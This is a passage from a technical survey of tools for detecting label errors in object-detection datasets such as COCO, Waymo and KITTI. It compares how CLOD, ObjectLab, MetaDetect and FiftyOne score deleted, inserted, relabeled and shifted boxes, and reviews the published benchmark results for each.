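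Like Proposition 1 for loss inspection, this proof does not cover attacks that depend on the image. If an attacker changes the label to "bicycle" only for cars with a roof box, the estimated joint distribution still has one cell for "labeled bicycle, truly car", so it cannot show which cars are affected.

### From images to boxes

Confident learning cannot be applied directly to boxes because a detector's predictions do not correspond one to one with the labels. CLOD, by Chachuła and colleagues, groups labels and predictions into clusters and treats each cluster as an image that may have several class labels.

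It takes its scoring formula for such images from *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022). That paper treats the label as a series of yes-or-no answers, one per class, and computes a self-confidence for each. If the model gives a class probability p, the self-confidence is p when the label includes that class and 1 − p when it doesn't.

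CLOD runs as follows:

1. A detector predicts boxes on images it was not trained on.
2. Within each image, the software clusters labels and predictions, using 1 − IoU as the distance. With single linkage, a box joins a cluster if it is close enough to any one member. The default threshold is 0.5, so two boxes with an IoU above 0.5 always end up together.
3. Each cluster gets a label row with one column per class and one for background. A class column contains 1 if the cluster includes a label of that class and 0 otherwise. The background column contains 1 only if the cluster has no label.
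4. Each cluster also gets a probability row. A class column contains the highest confidence among the predictions of that class, or 0 if there are none. The background column contains 1 only if the cluster has no prediction.
5. The software computes the self-confidence in every column.
6. It sorts these values from highest to lowest and runs through them with an exponential moving average. The running score starts at the highest value, and each later value s changes it to 0.8 × s + 0.2 × the previous score.
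7. The final score applies to every label in the cluster. If there is no label, the predictions become candidates for a deletion with that score.

The 0.8 in step 6 is the parameter alpha. The lowest self-confidence gets 80% of the weight, the next lowest gets 16%, and the third and fourth lowest get 3.2% and 0.64% if there are enough columns. Thyagarajan and colleagues chose 0.8 as a compromise, because a higher alpha was generally better at finding examples with any error but worse at ranking those with many errors first. They tuned it on synthetic data with simple classifiers, not on boxes.

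CLOD's published score uses neither the class thresholds nor the joint distribution, so it does not assume class-dependent noise, but the exactness proofs of Northcutt and colleagues do not cover it. Without class thresholds, correct labels will also tend to score low in classes that are difficult for the detector.

### Worked clusters

With two classes and background, each row has three columns and the final score is

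0.8 × lowest + 0.16 × middle + 0.04 × highest.

Here are five clusters, with the columns in the order car, pedestrian, background:

| Cluster | Label row | Probability row | Self-confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrian, no prediction | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.04 |
| Deleted pedestrian, predicted at 0.9 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.056 |
| Car labeled "pedestrian", predicted as a car at 0.9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 1 | 0.056 |
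| Correct pedestrian, predicted at 0.9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.9, 1 | 0.92 |
| Correct pedestrian, missed by the detector | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.04 |

Adding more classes does not change these scores, because each extra column has a self-confidence of 1 and comes at the start of the average.

The inserted pedestrian and the missed one have identical rows, so no choice of alpha or threshold can separate them. Loss inspection has the same weakness, but its scores vary with the probability the detector assigns to the labeled object. CLOD gives every lone label without a prediction the same score of 0.04, so a reviewer has to look at them in arbitrary order.

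The contents of a cluster also indicate the type of error. Predictions without a label suggest a deletion, and a label without predictions suggests an insertion. If the cluster contains both, the error is probably a relabeling when their classes differ and a shift when they match. The predictions in the cluster can serve as suggested corrections.

#### What the score cannot see

A cluster's score does not include the IoU, so shifting a box affects the score only if the box leaves its cluster. The car label in the street scene had an IoU of 0.6 with a prediction a quarter of its width away, so the two would share a cluster, and the label would still score 0.92 if the prediction had a confidence of 0.9. If the label is shifted by half its width instead, the IoU drops to 0.33. The label is then alone in its cluster with a score of 0.04, and the prediction forms a second cluster that looks like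 a deletion. A weak prediction between the two boxes can still join them, because single linkage merges boxes connected by a chain of neighbors.

Crowds can hide deletions in a similar way. If two pedestrians overlap with an IoU above 0.5, their boxes share a cluster. If one label is deleted, the cluster still has the other pedestrian's label and the pedestrian predictions, so it scores as correct.

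An isolated prediction with confidence p and no label scores 0.2 − 0.16p, so CLOD ranks these possible deleted labels in the same order as the detector's confidence alone. A label supported only by predictions of its own class scores 0.2 + 0.8p. On a single list, even the least confident unmatched prediction therefore ranks as more suspect than any such label. An auditor could avoid this by discarding low-confidence predictions or listing possible deletions separately.

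A deleted box gets no score if the detector predicts nothing at its location. In their 2025 study of pedestrians in KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues found that methods of this kind failed to detect up to 44% of missing labels, mainly because the detectors did not propose a box for them.

### Tests on COCO and Waymo

Chachuła and colleagues tested CLOD on COCO and on 10,000 front-camera frames from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving footage. Their detectors were Faster R-CNN, YOLO and RetinaNet, another one-stage design. They simulated five kinds of error:

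- **Relabeling:** a new class, drawn with equal probability from all classes.
- **Shift in position:** a move in a random direction, in proportion to the size of the box.
- **Shift in size:** growth or shrinkage by a fixed factor.
- **Insertion:** a box of random size and class.
- **Deletion:** removal of a random box.

They first measured how much each kind of corruption in the training labels lowered detection accuracy. Relabeling lowered it most, followed by insertion and deletion. Shifts of 25% lowered it least.

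The test of CLOD used detectors trained on the published training labels, without added errors, and a separate validation set in which 20% of the examples were corrupted. The predictions were therefore held out, but the experiment did not use k folds. An auditor who has only suspect data must train on corrupted labels, and Schubert and colleagues found that this weakened loss inspection considerably. The CLOD results don't show how much it would weaken CLOD.

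CLOD detected insertions best and relabelings almost as well. It did about as well as guessing on small changes in position or size, but it caught 50% changes as often as the other errors. The clustering threshold would explain this difference, since a 25% sideways move or resizing leaves the IoU above 0.5, and a 50% one lowers it below 0.5.

The paper's abstract gives the recall of nearly 80% at a false positive rate below 0.1 but doesn't mention that this figure excludes deletions. The figure also can't apply to small shifts, given the results for them.

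Scoring takes little time compared with the k training runs an audit requires. CLOD processed about 4,000 annotations per second, and rating COCO took roughly 17 minutes and 17 GiB of memory.

#### Comparison with ObjectLab

Chachuła and colleagues also compared CLOD with ObjectLab. They used ObjectLab's scores for individual boxes rather than its scores for whole images, and tuned both methods by grid search. The figures are AUROC values.

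| Simulated error | COCO, CLOD | COCO, ObjectLab | Waymo, CLOD | Waymo, ObjectLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.854 |
| Shift in position | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Shift in size | 0.850 | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Insertion | 0.897 | – | 0.967 | – |
| Deletion | 0.710 | 0.524 | 0.705 | 0.564 |

CLOD's advantage over ObjectLab is clearest in detecting insertions, which ObjectLab does not score, and deletions, where ObjectLab performs close to chance. ObjectLab is much better than CLOD at detecting relabelings on Waymo, and Chachuła and colleagues suggest that ObjectLab may be the better choice for finding wrong classes in small, uniform datasets with few classes.

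#### Real labels

For the unaltered labels, Chachuła and colleagues chose a review cutoff of 0.039, which selected only 878 boxes in Waymo and 25,144 in COCO. If the software follows the published formula, this cutoff misses the simplest insertions, because a lone label with no prediction scores exactly 0.04. Labels below the cutoff are in clusters with more conflict, such as a "person" label where the detector confidently predicts two other classes. The steep rise in the number of boxes just above the cutoff may well come from labels scoring 0.04, many of them on real objects that the detector missed.

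Chachuła and colleagues looked through the low-scoring boxes and found groups of people or umbrellas inside a single box, a sculpture labeled "person", and vehicles in Waymo that were almost entirely hidden. Waymo's annotators had video from several cameras, so some of the vehicle labels may be right even though a single frame doesn't support them. Chachuła and colleagues did not count how many flags were correct, and Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of natural errors does not include CLOD.

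### Accuracy after cleaning

The abstract also reports that automatic cleaning raised mAP by 16% to 46%. Chachuła and colleagues applied the top 20% of CLOD's suggestions to each dataset and trained Faster R-CNN on the cleaned data. They compared this with two human revisions: Sama-Coco (a re-annotation of COCO) and a version of the Waymo images in which they had checked 12% by hand. Another variant kept only the suggestions that matched a box in the human revision.

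| Labels for training and validation | COCO, mAP | Waymo, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 31.0 |
| Human revision | 31.8 | 23.7 |
| CLOD suggestions | 36.6 | 45.2 |
| Suggestions matched to the human revision | 35.6 | 31.5 |

These gains are weak evidence of better labels, because CLOD changed the validation labels as well as the training labels. Chachuła and colleagues corrected both because adding small objects only to the training set would, in their view, make the evaluation unfair. But the suggested corrections and the final detector both came from Faster R-CNN models, so the detector may have scored well because its predictions resembled those used to correct the validation labels. They name this bias as a possible explanation and call for a test with two different architectures.

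The number of boxes also rose on COCO from 886,284 to 4,085,931, or from about 7 per image to 33, and fell by more than a fifth on Waymo. Removing labels on objects that the detector misses makes the validation set easier, whether or not the labels were wrong. On COCO, mAP rose from 18.1 to 32.5 for small objects but fell from 40.0 to 35.9 for large ones. On Waymo, the suggestions that agreed with the human revision raised mAP by only half a point over the original labels.

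### The 2026 variant for small detectors

Yu and colleagues work with detectors that must run on farm equipment, so they cannot be made larger. Their method, Model-Driven Data Correction (MDDC), keeps CLOD's clusters, score and alpha of 0.8. It adds the automatic repairs described earlier and retrains the same detector, YOLOv8n (only about 3 million parameters), on the corrected labels. The validation labels stay fixed throughout, which removes the main weakness of CLOD's accuracy test.

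However, the auditor model trains on the same labels it scores, and Yu and colleagues describe no cross-validation. The model could therefore memorize those labels, which held-out predictions are meant to prevent. A small network that stops training early may memorize less than a large one, but they did not measure this.

Yu and colleagues tested MDDC on four datasets of crops and weeds, with between 848 and 7,862 images. With 5% simulated errors, it recognized 85% to 89% of them on average, depending on the dataset, and with 20% it recognized 77% to 83%. At the 20% level, deletions were the easiest type to recognize, at 85% to 90%, and shifts were the hardest, at 67% to 72%. In the CLOD tests, deletions were harder to find than insertions or relabelings. Yu and colleagues give no false positive rates, so their results don't show whether MDDC finds deletions better or just flags more boxes.

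The accuracy results for MDDC are inconsistent. With 10% simulated errors in the training labels of the first dataset, YOLOv8n reached an mAP of 60.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. One table shows this rising to 65.8 with MDDC's corrections and 69.6 with fully human-verified labels. The comparison with other methods instead lists 69.6 for MDDC, and its MDDC figures for the other three datasets also match the earlier results for human-verified labels. If the lower figures are correct, ObjectLab beats MDDC on all four datasets, with 68.4 on the first.

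Yu and colleagues claim improvements of 5% to 25%. The lower figures amount to a gain of about 8% over the uncorrected labels, and the higher ones to at most 15%.

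## ObjectLab and other label-error tools

CLOD gives an inserted pedestrian box the same score as a correctly labeled pedestrian that the detector missed, and this score marks both as highly suspicious. ObjectLab gives both the best possible score, so it avoids many false alarms on difficult objects but misses most inserted boxes.

ObjectLab needs only box labels and held-out predictions, so it works with any detector that returns boxes, classes and confidences. Tkachenko and colleagues developed it at Cleanlab, which publishes the method in its open-source Python library, cleanlab. The paper and the library differ in several details, and one affects which deletions the tool can find.

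### Comparing two boxes

IoU is 0 for any two boxes that do not overlap, whether they are 5 pixels apart or 500. To avoid such ties, ObjectLab adds a small term for distance:

similarity = 0.9 × IoU + 0.1 × exp(−d / 0.1).

The software computes d as the Euclidean distance between the two boxes' edge coordinates (left, top, right and bottom), scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the image. For the car in the street scene, with a prediction 50 pixels to the right of the label, IoU is 0.6 and d is about 0.055, so the similarity is 0.60. Identical boxes have a similarity of 1, and boxes that do not overlap score below 0.1.

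The library measures the distance between the centers of the boxes instead. It also uses alpha as the weight of IoU, whereas the paper uses it as the weight of the distance term. Copying the paper's alpha of 0.1 into the library's functions therefore gives IoU a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.9.

### Three scores

ObjectLab ignores predictions with confidence at or below 0.5 when computing its scores, and counts only predictions above 0.95 as evidence of a wrong class or a missing box. All scores run from 0 (doubtful) to 1 (good).

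- **Badly located.** Each label scores its similarity to the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class. If there is no such prediction, the label scores 1.
- **Swapped.** Each label scores 1 minus its similarity to the most similar prediction of a different class with a confidence above 0.95. If there is no such prediction, it scores 1.
- **Overlooked.** This score belongs to predictions instead of labels. A prediction above 0.95 with no label nearby scores close to 0.

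The car label with the 50-pixel shift has a badly-located score of 0.60, and doubling the shift lowers it to 0.33. CLOD would not register the smaller shift. Tkachenko and colleagues give labels without an overlapping prediction a score of 1 because they saw that most errors by well-trained detectors were missed objects or false detections, and that the boxes on correctly detected objects usually fitted well.

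Suppose the car has the label "bicycle" and the detector predicts "car" at 0.97, with a box only 10 pixels off. The swapped score is 0.10. If the confidence were 0.90, the score would be 1, and the relabeling would be undetectable from any of the three scores.

The strict threshold also prevents some false alarms. In one COCO image, the detector classified a hairbrush as a zebra with moderate confidence. ObjectLab gave the image a perfect score, while a simple comparison of labels and predictions gave it the worst possible score. The threshold does not help when two real objects of different classes overlap. If the boxes for a cyclist and a bicycle have an IoU of 0.4 and the detector predicts both with high confidence, each correct label gets a swapped score of about 0.6.

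### The printed rule for missing boxes

The paper's Algorithm 4, which computes the overlooked score, appears to contain a mistake. For each confident prediction, it collects the labels of the same class that have an IoU of exactly 0 with the prediction. If there are any, the score is the similarity to the closest one. If there are none, the score is

lowest similarity × (1 − confidence),

where the lowest similarity is the smallest value between any label and any prediction in the dataset.

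This rule fails on a correct label. If the detector finds the labeled car with a confidence of 0.98, the rule leaves the car's label out of the comparison because it overlaps the prediction. If the image has no other car, the prediction scores almost 0, the same score it would get if the car had no label. The accompanying text describes a different rule, in which the score depends on the nearest label of the same class.

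The released code instead uses the overlap condition to skip any prediction that overlaps a label of any class, and scores only the rest. The labeled car then causes no alarm, and an unlabeled pedestrian standing alone still scores close to 0.

The code's rule can miss deleted labels because it excludes any prediction that overlaps an unrelated label by even one pixel. If the pedestrian is stepping off the curb in front of the parked car, the predicted pedestrian box overlaps the car's label, so the overlooked score misses the deletion. It also misses an unlabeled cup on a labeled dining table. The swapped score rarely catches these errors, because a small box inside a large one has a low similarity to it.

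Other labels of the same class also weaken the signal. A pedestrian whose label was deleted scores almost 0 if the image has no other labeled pedestrian, but can score several hundredths if it stands near one. The next two steps amplify that small difference.

### From boxes to one image score

ObjectLab pools each of its three kinds of score over the image, then combines the results. It uses softmin pooling, a weighted average in which a box with score q has a weight proportional to exp(1 − q). Tkachenko and colleagues chose this as a compromise between an average, where many good boxes would hide a bad one, and a minimum, which would ignore every box but the worst.

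As printed, the formula is much closer to an average than to a minimum. A box scoring 0.02 has a weight of exp(0.98), or 2.66, and a perfect box has a weight of 1. With one box of each kind, the pooled score is

(2.66 × 0.02 + 1 × 1) / (2.66 + 1) = 0.29.

With nine perfect boxes beside the bad one, it is 0.78. A crowded image could therefore hide a serious error.

The code divides the exponent by a setting called the temperature, so the weight becomes proportional to exp((1 − q) / T). The printed formula corresponds to T = 1. Lower temperatures bring the result closer to the minimum:

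| Temperature | One bad box and one perfect box | One bad box and nine perfect boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a temperature of 0.1, even 99 perfect boxes would raise the pooled score only to 0.025, so crowding no longer hides a severe error, though it can still hide a milder one. For example, if a shifted label scores 0.5 and every other label scores 0.9, a realistic value for good boxes, the pooled score is 0.51 with one other label and 0.69 with 49.

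This dilution affects deleted boxes less. The code drops skipped predictions before pooling, so the number of correctly labeled objects does not affect the overlooked score.

The image score is the cube root of the product of the three pooled scores (their geometric mean). The cube root raises low scores, so an image with two perfect pooled scores and a third of 0.02 scores 0.27. Its effect on the street scene depends heavily on the type of corruption. The values below use the paper's similarity formula and the code's overlap rule, and assume a temperature low enough for the worst box to dominate.

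| Corruption | Lowest box score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deleted, predicted at 0.98, away from all labels | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Pedestrian deleted, predicted box just touching the car's label | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Car labeled "bicycle", predicted as a car at 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Car labeled "bicycle", predicted as a car at 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Car label shifted by a quarter of its width | 0.60 | 0.84 |
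| Pedestrian inserted on empty road | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Isolated deletions therefore rank first, followed by relabelings and then shifts. An auditor who cares more about one type of error can change the weights of the three scores in the library, or use only one score. The library can also return scores for individual boxes, so reviewers don't have to search a flagged image for the error.

### Cleanlab's flags

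The library has two ways of turning scores into flags, and they can flag different images. The simpler one flags every image with a score at or below a cutoff, 0.1 by default. If only one of the three pooled scores is low, it has to be 0.001 or less for the image to be flagged. Isolated deletions can score that low, but the relabeling in the table scores much higher.

Cleanlab's *Finding Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets*, a tutorial that uses COCO images, sets the cutoff at 0.5 instead. Its most suspicious image, with a score of 0.00007, has no label for a person's reflection in a mirror. Another image, which has no label for a woman in the foreground, scores 0.38, so the default cutoff would have missed her. A cutoff of 0.5 also flags the relabeling in the street scene, but still misses the shifted car.

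The other way, a function called find_label_issues, judges each box before any pooling. In Cleanlab's code, a box counts as an error if

box score ≤ average precision of its class × scale factor × factor for the error type.

One such box is enough to flag the image, however many good boxes it contains. The good boxes can affect only the image's rank, because the function sorts flagged images by the pooled image score. The formula uses the detector's average precision for each class, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A class that the detector handles well gets a higher flagging threshold, and so more flags, than one it handles badly.

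This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but the thresholds depend on the labels being checked. Corrupted labels conflict with correct predictions, which lowers the class's average precision and makes the tool less likely to flag errors. A relabeled box also gets the threshold of the wrong class, so a car labeled "bicycle" is easier to miss if the detector is poor at bicycles. Both effects follow from the formula, but their size in practice is unknown. They matter mainly for relabeled and shifted boxes, since isolated deletions score so low that almost any threshold catches them.

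### Why inserted boxes score well

The inserted pedestrian is on an empty stretch of road, where the detector predicts nothing. Its badly-located score is 1 because no pedestrian prediction overlaps the label. Its swapped score is almost 1 because the confident predictions for the car, the bicycle and the traffic light are elsewhere in the frame, so the label's similarity to each is almost 0. Without any confident predictions of other classes, the swapped score would be exactly 1. The overlooked score applies only to predictions, and the inserted box does not create a prediction.

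ObjectLab also does not penalize a correct label on an object that the detector misses. Tkachenko and colleagues show a COCO image with a correctly labeled sports ball that their detector failed to recognize. They present the image's perfect score as an advantage over a method that flagged it. The score would have been the same if an annotator had labeled a ball that wasn't there.

An inserted box still lowers the swapped score if it covers an object that the detector confidently assigns to another class, as a relabeling would. The library also checks for pairs of labels that nearly coincide but have different classes, so an inserted box that forms such a pair gets the lowest possible swapped score, as does the other label. This check needs no predictions, and an auditor can switch it off.

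Tkachenko and colleagues encountered no extra boxes, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because ObjectLab does not rank them at the top and loss inspection did find some on COCO.

An inserted box can also hide other corruptions. If "train" is a valid class and someone adds a "train" label covering the whole frame, every prediction overlaps a label. The code therefore skips every prediction and the overlooked score is 1, however many pedestrian labels are missing. The giant box itself gets a nearly perfect score if the detector predicts no train. A reviewer who opened the image would notice the box at once, but the score would not flag the image for review. This conclusion comes from reading the released code, not from running a test.

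The library does include summaries that might reveal large numbers of inserted boxes. It can list the number of labeled and predicted boxes in each image, the box sizes, and the share of each class among labels and among predictions. A large surplus of labeled pedestrians over predicted ones would be worth checking, but a few well-placed insertions would probably be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

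### Tests

Tkachenko and colleagues tested ObjectLab with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the more accurate Detectron-X101. Their first test set, COCO-bench, consists of the 2,171 re-annotated COCO images, of which 251 are mislabeled. It covers five classes: person, chair, cup, car and traffic light.

The second, SYNTHIA, contains 5,000 computer-generated street scenes. The graphics engine supplies exact labels. Tkachenko and colleagues then deleted, relabeled or shifted some boxes at random, but added none, so that 22% of the images had at least one error. The images come from video, and a gap of at least 28 frames between them reduces near-duplicates in different folds.

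The table compares ObjectLab with three other methods, giving precision at 100 with average precision in brackets. Per-image mAP measures how well the predictions in one image match its labels and treats a poor match as a sign of bad labels. The tile method divides the image into a grid and checks each tile as a small classification problem. The third method averages CLOD's cluster scores over each image.

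| Dataset and detector | ObjectLab | Per-image mAP | Tiles | CLOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-bench, Detectron-X101 | 0.49 (0.365) | 0.20 (0.222) | 0.26 (0.284) | 0.18 (0.27) |
| COCO-bench, Faster R-CNN | 0.43 (0.273) | 0.26 (0.171) | 0.32 (0.283) | 0.16 (0.26) |
| SYNTHIA, Detectron-X101 | 0.89 (0.502) | 0.39 (0.313) | 0.18 (0.280) | 0.13 (0.25) |
| SYNTHIA, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 (0.46) | 0.30 (0.309) | 0.25 (0.309) | 0.11 (0.23) |

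ObjectLab has by far the best precision at 100 in every row. Its lead in average precision is smaller, and the tile method scores slightly higher with Faster R-CNN on COCO-bench. Tkachenko and colleagues nevertheless describe ObjectLab as better with either detector.

The CLOD column is weak evidence of how well CLOD finds bad boxes. On SYNTHIA, picking images at random would give a precision of 0.22, twice CLOD's precision in one row. The averaging is a likely cause, because one bad cluster barely changes the mean for an image with many objects. CLOD performed much better relative to ObjectLab when Chachuła and colleagues scored individual boxes.

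ObjectLab's results are weaker on longer lists. If reviewers check exactly as many images as there are mislabeled ones, precision and recall are equal. With Detectron-X101, ObjectLab then scores 0.34 on COCO-bench and 0.44 on SYNTHIA. COCO-bench has 251 mislabeled images, so a reviewer who checked the 251 top-ranked images would find about 85 of the mislabeled ones. The same kind of check on SYNTHIA would miss more than half, even though its errors are simulated and of the three types ObjectLab was built to detect.

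The full COCO training set, with 118,000 images and 80 classes, has no list of true errors, so Tkachenko and colleagues inspected the 100 lowest-scoring images from each method. With Detectron-X101, 71 of ObjectLab's images were mislabeled, compared with 22 for per-image mAP. With Faster R-CNN, the counts were 57 and 17.

The 0.71 on the full COCO set looks better than the 0.49 on COCO-bench partly because the full set is larger. The top 100 images are less than 0.1% of the full set but almost 5% of COCO-bench, so the full-set figure covers only the most obvious cases. It also does not measure recall. After inspecting images throughout the ranking, Tkachenko and colleagues estimate that about 5% of COCO images have a deletion, 3% a badly placed box and 0.7% a wrong class. Roughly 5,900 images would then have deletions, and a list of 100 could include only a small fraction of them.

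Some flags pointed to inconsistent labeling rules. COCO's annotators labeled photographs of people as "person" in some images but not in others, and gave some SUVs the class "car" and others "truck". The team has to choose a rule before correcting such labels.

### FiftyOne and MetaDetect

FiftyOne, Voxel51's tool for browsing and checking image datasets, has a function called compute_mistakenness that matches box labels with overlapping predictions. It gives each matched label a class value, which is high when a confident prediction has a different class, and a location value, which is high when the two boxes overlap poorly. Labels without a matching prediction get a separate category.

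The function flags boxes without a match instead of scoring them. It flags a confident prediction without a matching label as a possible missing label, and a label without a matching prediction as possibly spurious. The output therefore covers all four corruptions. But the spurious flag is only a yes or no, so, as with CLOD, inserted pedestrians are mixed with correct labels on objects the detector missed, in no useful order.

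MetaDetect (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) estimates whether a detector's predictions are correct. It was not designed to audit labels. It counts the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression would normally discard and measures how much their positions, sizes and confidences vary. A small second model learns from these statistics to predict either whether the surviving box matches a real object or its IoU with that object.

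An auditor can apply this estimate to predictions that match no label. If the second model rates one as probably correct, the label file may be missing a box. The estimate can improve on the detector's own confidence, because several discarded boxes in nearly the same place are further evidence of an object. The audit can also find a relabeled or badly shifted box if it counts the detector's prediction for that object as unmatched. It misses a box inserted on empty road, because there is no prediction there to rate.

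The second model needs labels to learn which predictions are correct. Its design suggests that if it learns from the suspect labels, a consistent pattern of deleted boxes could teach it that predictions of those objects are false. Penquitt and colleagues tested MetaDetect and ObjectLab on natural errors in 2026.

### Tools and corruptions

The entries below follow from how each score works, except for the remark on street scenes, which comes from the BDD100k results of Schubert and colleagues. A "yes" means the corruption can change the score, but the tool may still miss it.

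| Tool | Deletion | Insertion | Relabeling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss inspection | If the detector proposes a box | Yes | Yes | Yes, but poorly on street scenes |
| CLOD | If the detector predicts a box outside other clusters | Yes, tied with correct labels on missed objects | Yes | If the label leaves the prediction's cluster |
| ObjectLab, released code | If a prediction above 0.95 overlaps no label | Only if the box coincides with another object or label | If a prediction of another class exceeds 0.95 | If the label still overlaps a prediction of its class |
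| Per-image mAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | If IoU falls below a matching threshold |
| FiftyOne mistakenness | If a confident prediction has no match | Yes, as a mark without a rank | Yes | While the label still has a match |
| MetaDetect | If the detector predicts a box | No | If the audit counts the prediction as unmatched | If the shift breaks the match |

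## Results on natural annotation errors

Most of the success rates so far come from errors that researchers created by changing good labels at random. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues collected tens of thousands of real annotation errors from four well-known datasets and used them to test loss inspection, ObjectLab and MetaDetect. In the main comparison, all three did worse than a much simpler method, which takes the predictions that match no label and sorts them by the detector's confidence.

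### Building the test set

The team re-annotated the 7,481 training images of KITTI, the 5,000 validation images of COCO, 11,540 images from Pascal VOC and the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. For the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, they kept the original labels and only added missing objects. The work took 5,000 paid hours and had three steps:

1. Annotators looked for one class at a time and put a point on every object that might belong to it, including doubtful ones. Three people did this in turn for each image, and each saw the earlier points.
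2. For each point, one annotator drew a tight box and a second checked it.
3. At least eleven people chose a class for the object in the box or answered "can't solve".

The share of votes for each class forms the object's soft label. If nine of eleven people vote "pedestrian", that class has a probability p of 0.82. Objects with unclear results received more votes, up to 44.

The voting screen suggested a class, and people tend to accept suggestions. For COCO's kitchen objects, the suggested class received 90% of the votes on average, compared with 73% when the screen suggested nothing. Penquitt and colleagues adjusted the votes for this effect, which lowered the average from 90% to 81%.

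The new labels contain 40% more objects than the original ones on COCO and 60% more on KITTI, but only 9% more on VOC and 5% more on Cityscapes. Experts searched 500 or 600 images per dataset for visible objects without a box. They found that the original labels missed 11% to 42% of the objects and the new ones 4% to 12%. The class names did not measurably improve, as experts judged about 1% to 4% of them clearly wrong in both versions.

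### What the annotators got wrong

Penquitt and colleagues matched the new boxes one to one with the original ones, and counted a new box as matched if the IoU was at least 0.5. They then defined three kinds of error:

- **Deletion:** the new box has no match, and its IoU with every original box is at most 0.1.
- **Shift:** the new box has no match but overlaps an original box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
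- **Relabeling:** the two boxes have an IoU above 0.7 but different classes.

The loose list contains every error with p of at least 0.5. The strict list contains only objects at least 40 pixels high with p of at least 0.8.

| Dataset | Deletions, loose | Shifts, loose | Relabelings, loose | Deletions, strict | Shifts, strict | Relabelings, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 | 2,229 | 1,318 | 56 |
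| COCO | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 | 2,685 | 3,497 | 98 |
| KITTI | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 | 761 | 1,290 | 25 |

The paper concludes that missing boxes are the main source of error in all four datasets. This is true of the loose list, but on the strict list shifted boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. A missing box can also be counted as a shift, for example when an unlabeled pedestrian stands next to a labeled one and their boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.2.

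The lists contain no insertions, although the re-annotation turned up candidates. Across the four datasets, 5,435 original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels. Reviewers examined each one and rejected 1,541, including 1,020 on COCO, four times the number of relabelings on COCO's loose list. Some of the rejected boxes were coarsely drawn around real objects. Still, the count casts doubt on the impression of Tkachenko and colleagues that annotators do not add superfluous boxes. It also means that an attacker's insertions would be mixed in with natural ones.

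### Scores on the loose list

Most of the methods ranked the same candidates, the Grounding DINO predictions that had an IoU below 0.5 with every original label of the same class. Keeping predictions with a confidence as low as 0.01 produced about 1.1 million candidates on COCO's 5,000 images.

The confidence ranking sorts these candidates by the detector's score, and MetaDetect sorts them by how likely it estimates each prediction is to be correct. For ObjectLab, Penquitt and colleagues multiplied each candidate's confidence by one minus the ObjectLab score of the whole image. Their test therefore measures whether the image score improves a confidence ranking, but doesn't evaluate ObjectLab's scores for individual boxes. Loss inspection needs a two-stage detector, so they ran it on Cascade R-CNN, and it generated its own candidates.

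The table gives the maximum F1 in percent, with precision and recall in brackets.

| Method | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranking | 34.2 (28.1, 43.8) | 43.5 (37.9, 51.1) | 59.3 (56.6, 62.3) | 44.1 (37.1, 54.3) |
| MetaDetect | 28.1 (24.1, 33.5) | 31.1 (29.5, 32.8) | 24.3 (51.2, 15.9) | 36.1 (43.0, 31.1) |
| ObjectLab, adapted | 29.7 (24.0, 38.8) | 30.8 (34.5, 27.9) | 36.9 (41.0, 33.5) | 25.7 (29.2, 23.0) |
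| Loss inspection | 26.0 (18.9, 41.5) | 19.2 (13.9, 31.1) | 22.9 (21.3, 24.8) | 9.6 (7.2, 14.3) |

On COCO, the confidence ranking's precision and recall imply about 32,600 flags, of which about 12,400 point to real errors. The ranking misses nearly as many errors as it finds. Reviewing the flags would be feasible for some teams. During the re-annotation, eleven votes on a COCO box took 21 seconds in total, so voting on all the flags would take about 190 hours, compared with about 6,600 hours for all 1.1 million candidates.

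These are maximum F1 values, so an auditor would probably do worse. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the confidence ranking's lead, though, because it also led on average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On COCO, average precision was 38.2% for confidence, 26.4% for MetaDetect, 21.0% for ObjectLab and 10.4% for loss inspection.

The IoU threshold of 0.1 for a correct flag is also lenient, since two boxes of equal size reach it when they overlap by only 18% of each box's area. In a crowd, a flag on one person could count as finding the missing label of a neighboring person.

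The test also puts loss inspection in particular at a disadvantage. The method can flag insertions, but the answer list has none, so flagging a genuine one can only lower its score. Penquitt and colleagues also do not mention using the filter that Schubert and colleagues used to keep correct labels on missed objects out of their deletion lists. The confidence ranking never considers existing labels, so it cannot find a box inserted on an empty road, but this does not lower its score in this test.

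The benchmark also does not give scores by type of error. Relabelings make up 1% of the loose list on COCO, so a method could miss all of them and lose only about one percentage point of recall. The results are informative about deletions and large shifts, but they are a poor guide to choosing a tool for detecting relabeled or inserted boxes.

### Changing the detector and the list

Cascade R-CNN was much less accurate than Grounding DINO on two of the datasets. Its mAP against the original labels was 20.3 on COCO and 23.3 on VOC, compared with 46.9 and 74.9 for Grounding DINO. To make the comparison fairer, Penquitt and colleagues repeated the test with Cascade R-CNN for every method. They also scored the methods on the strict list. The table gives the maximum F1 in percent.

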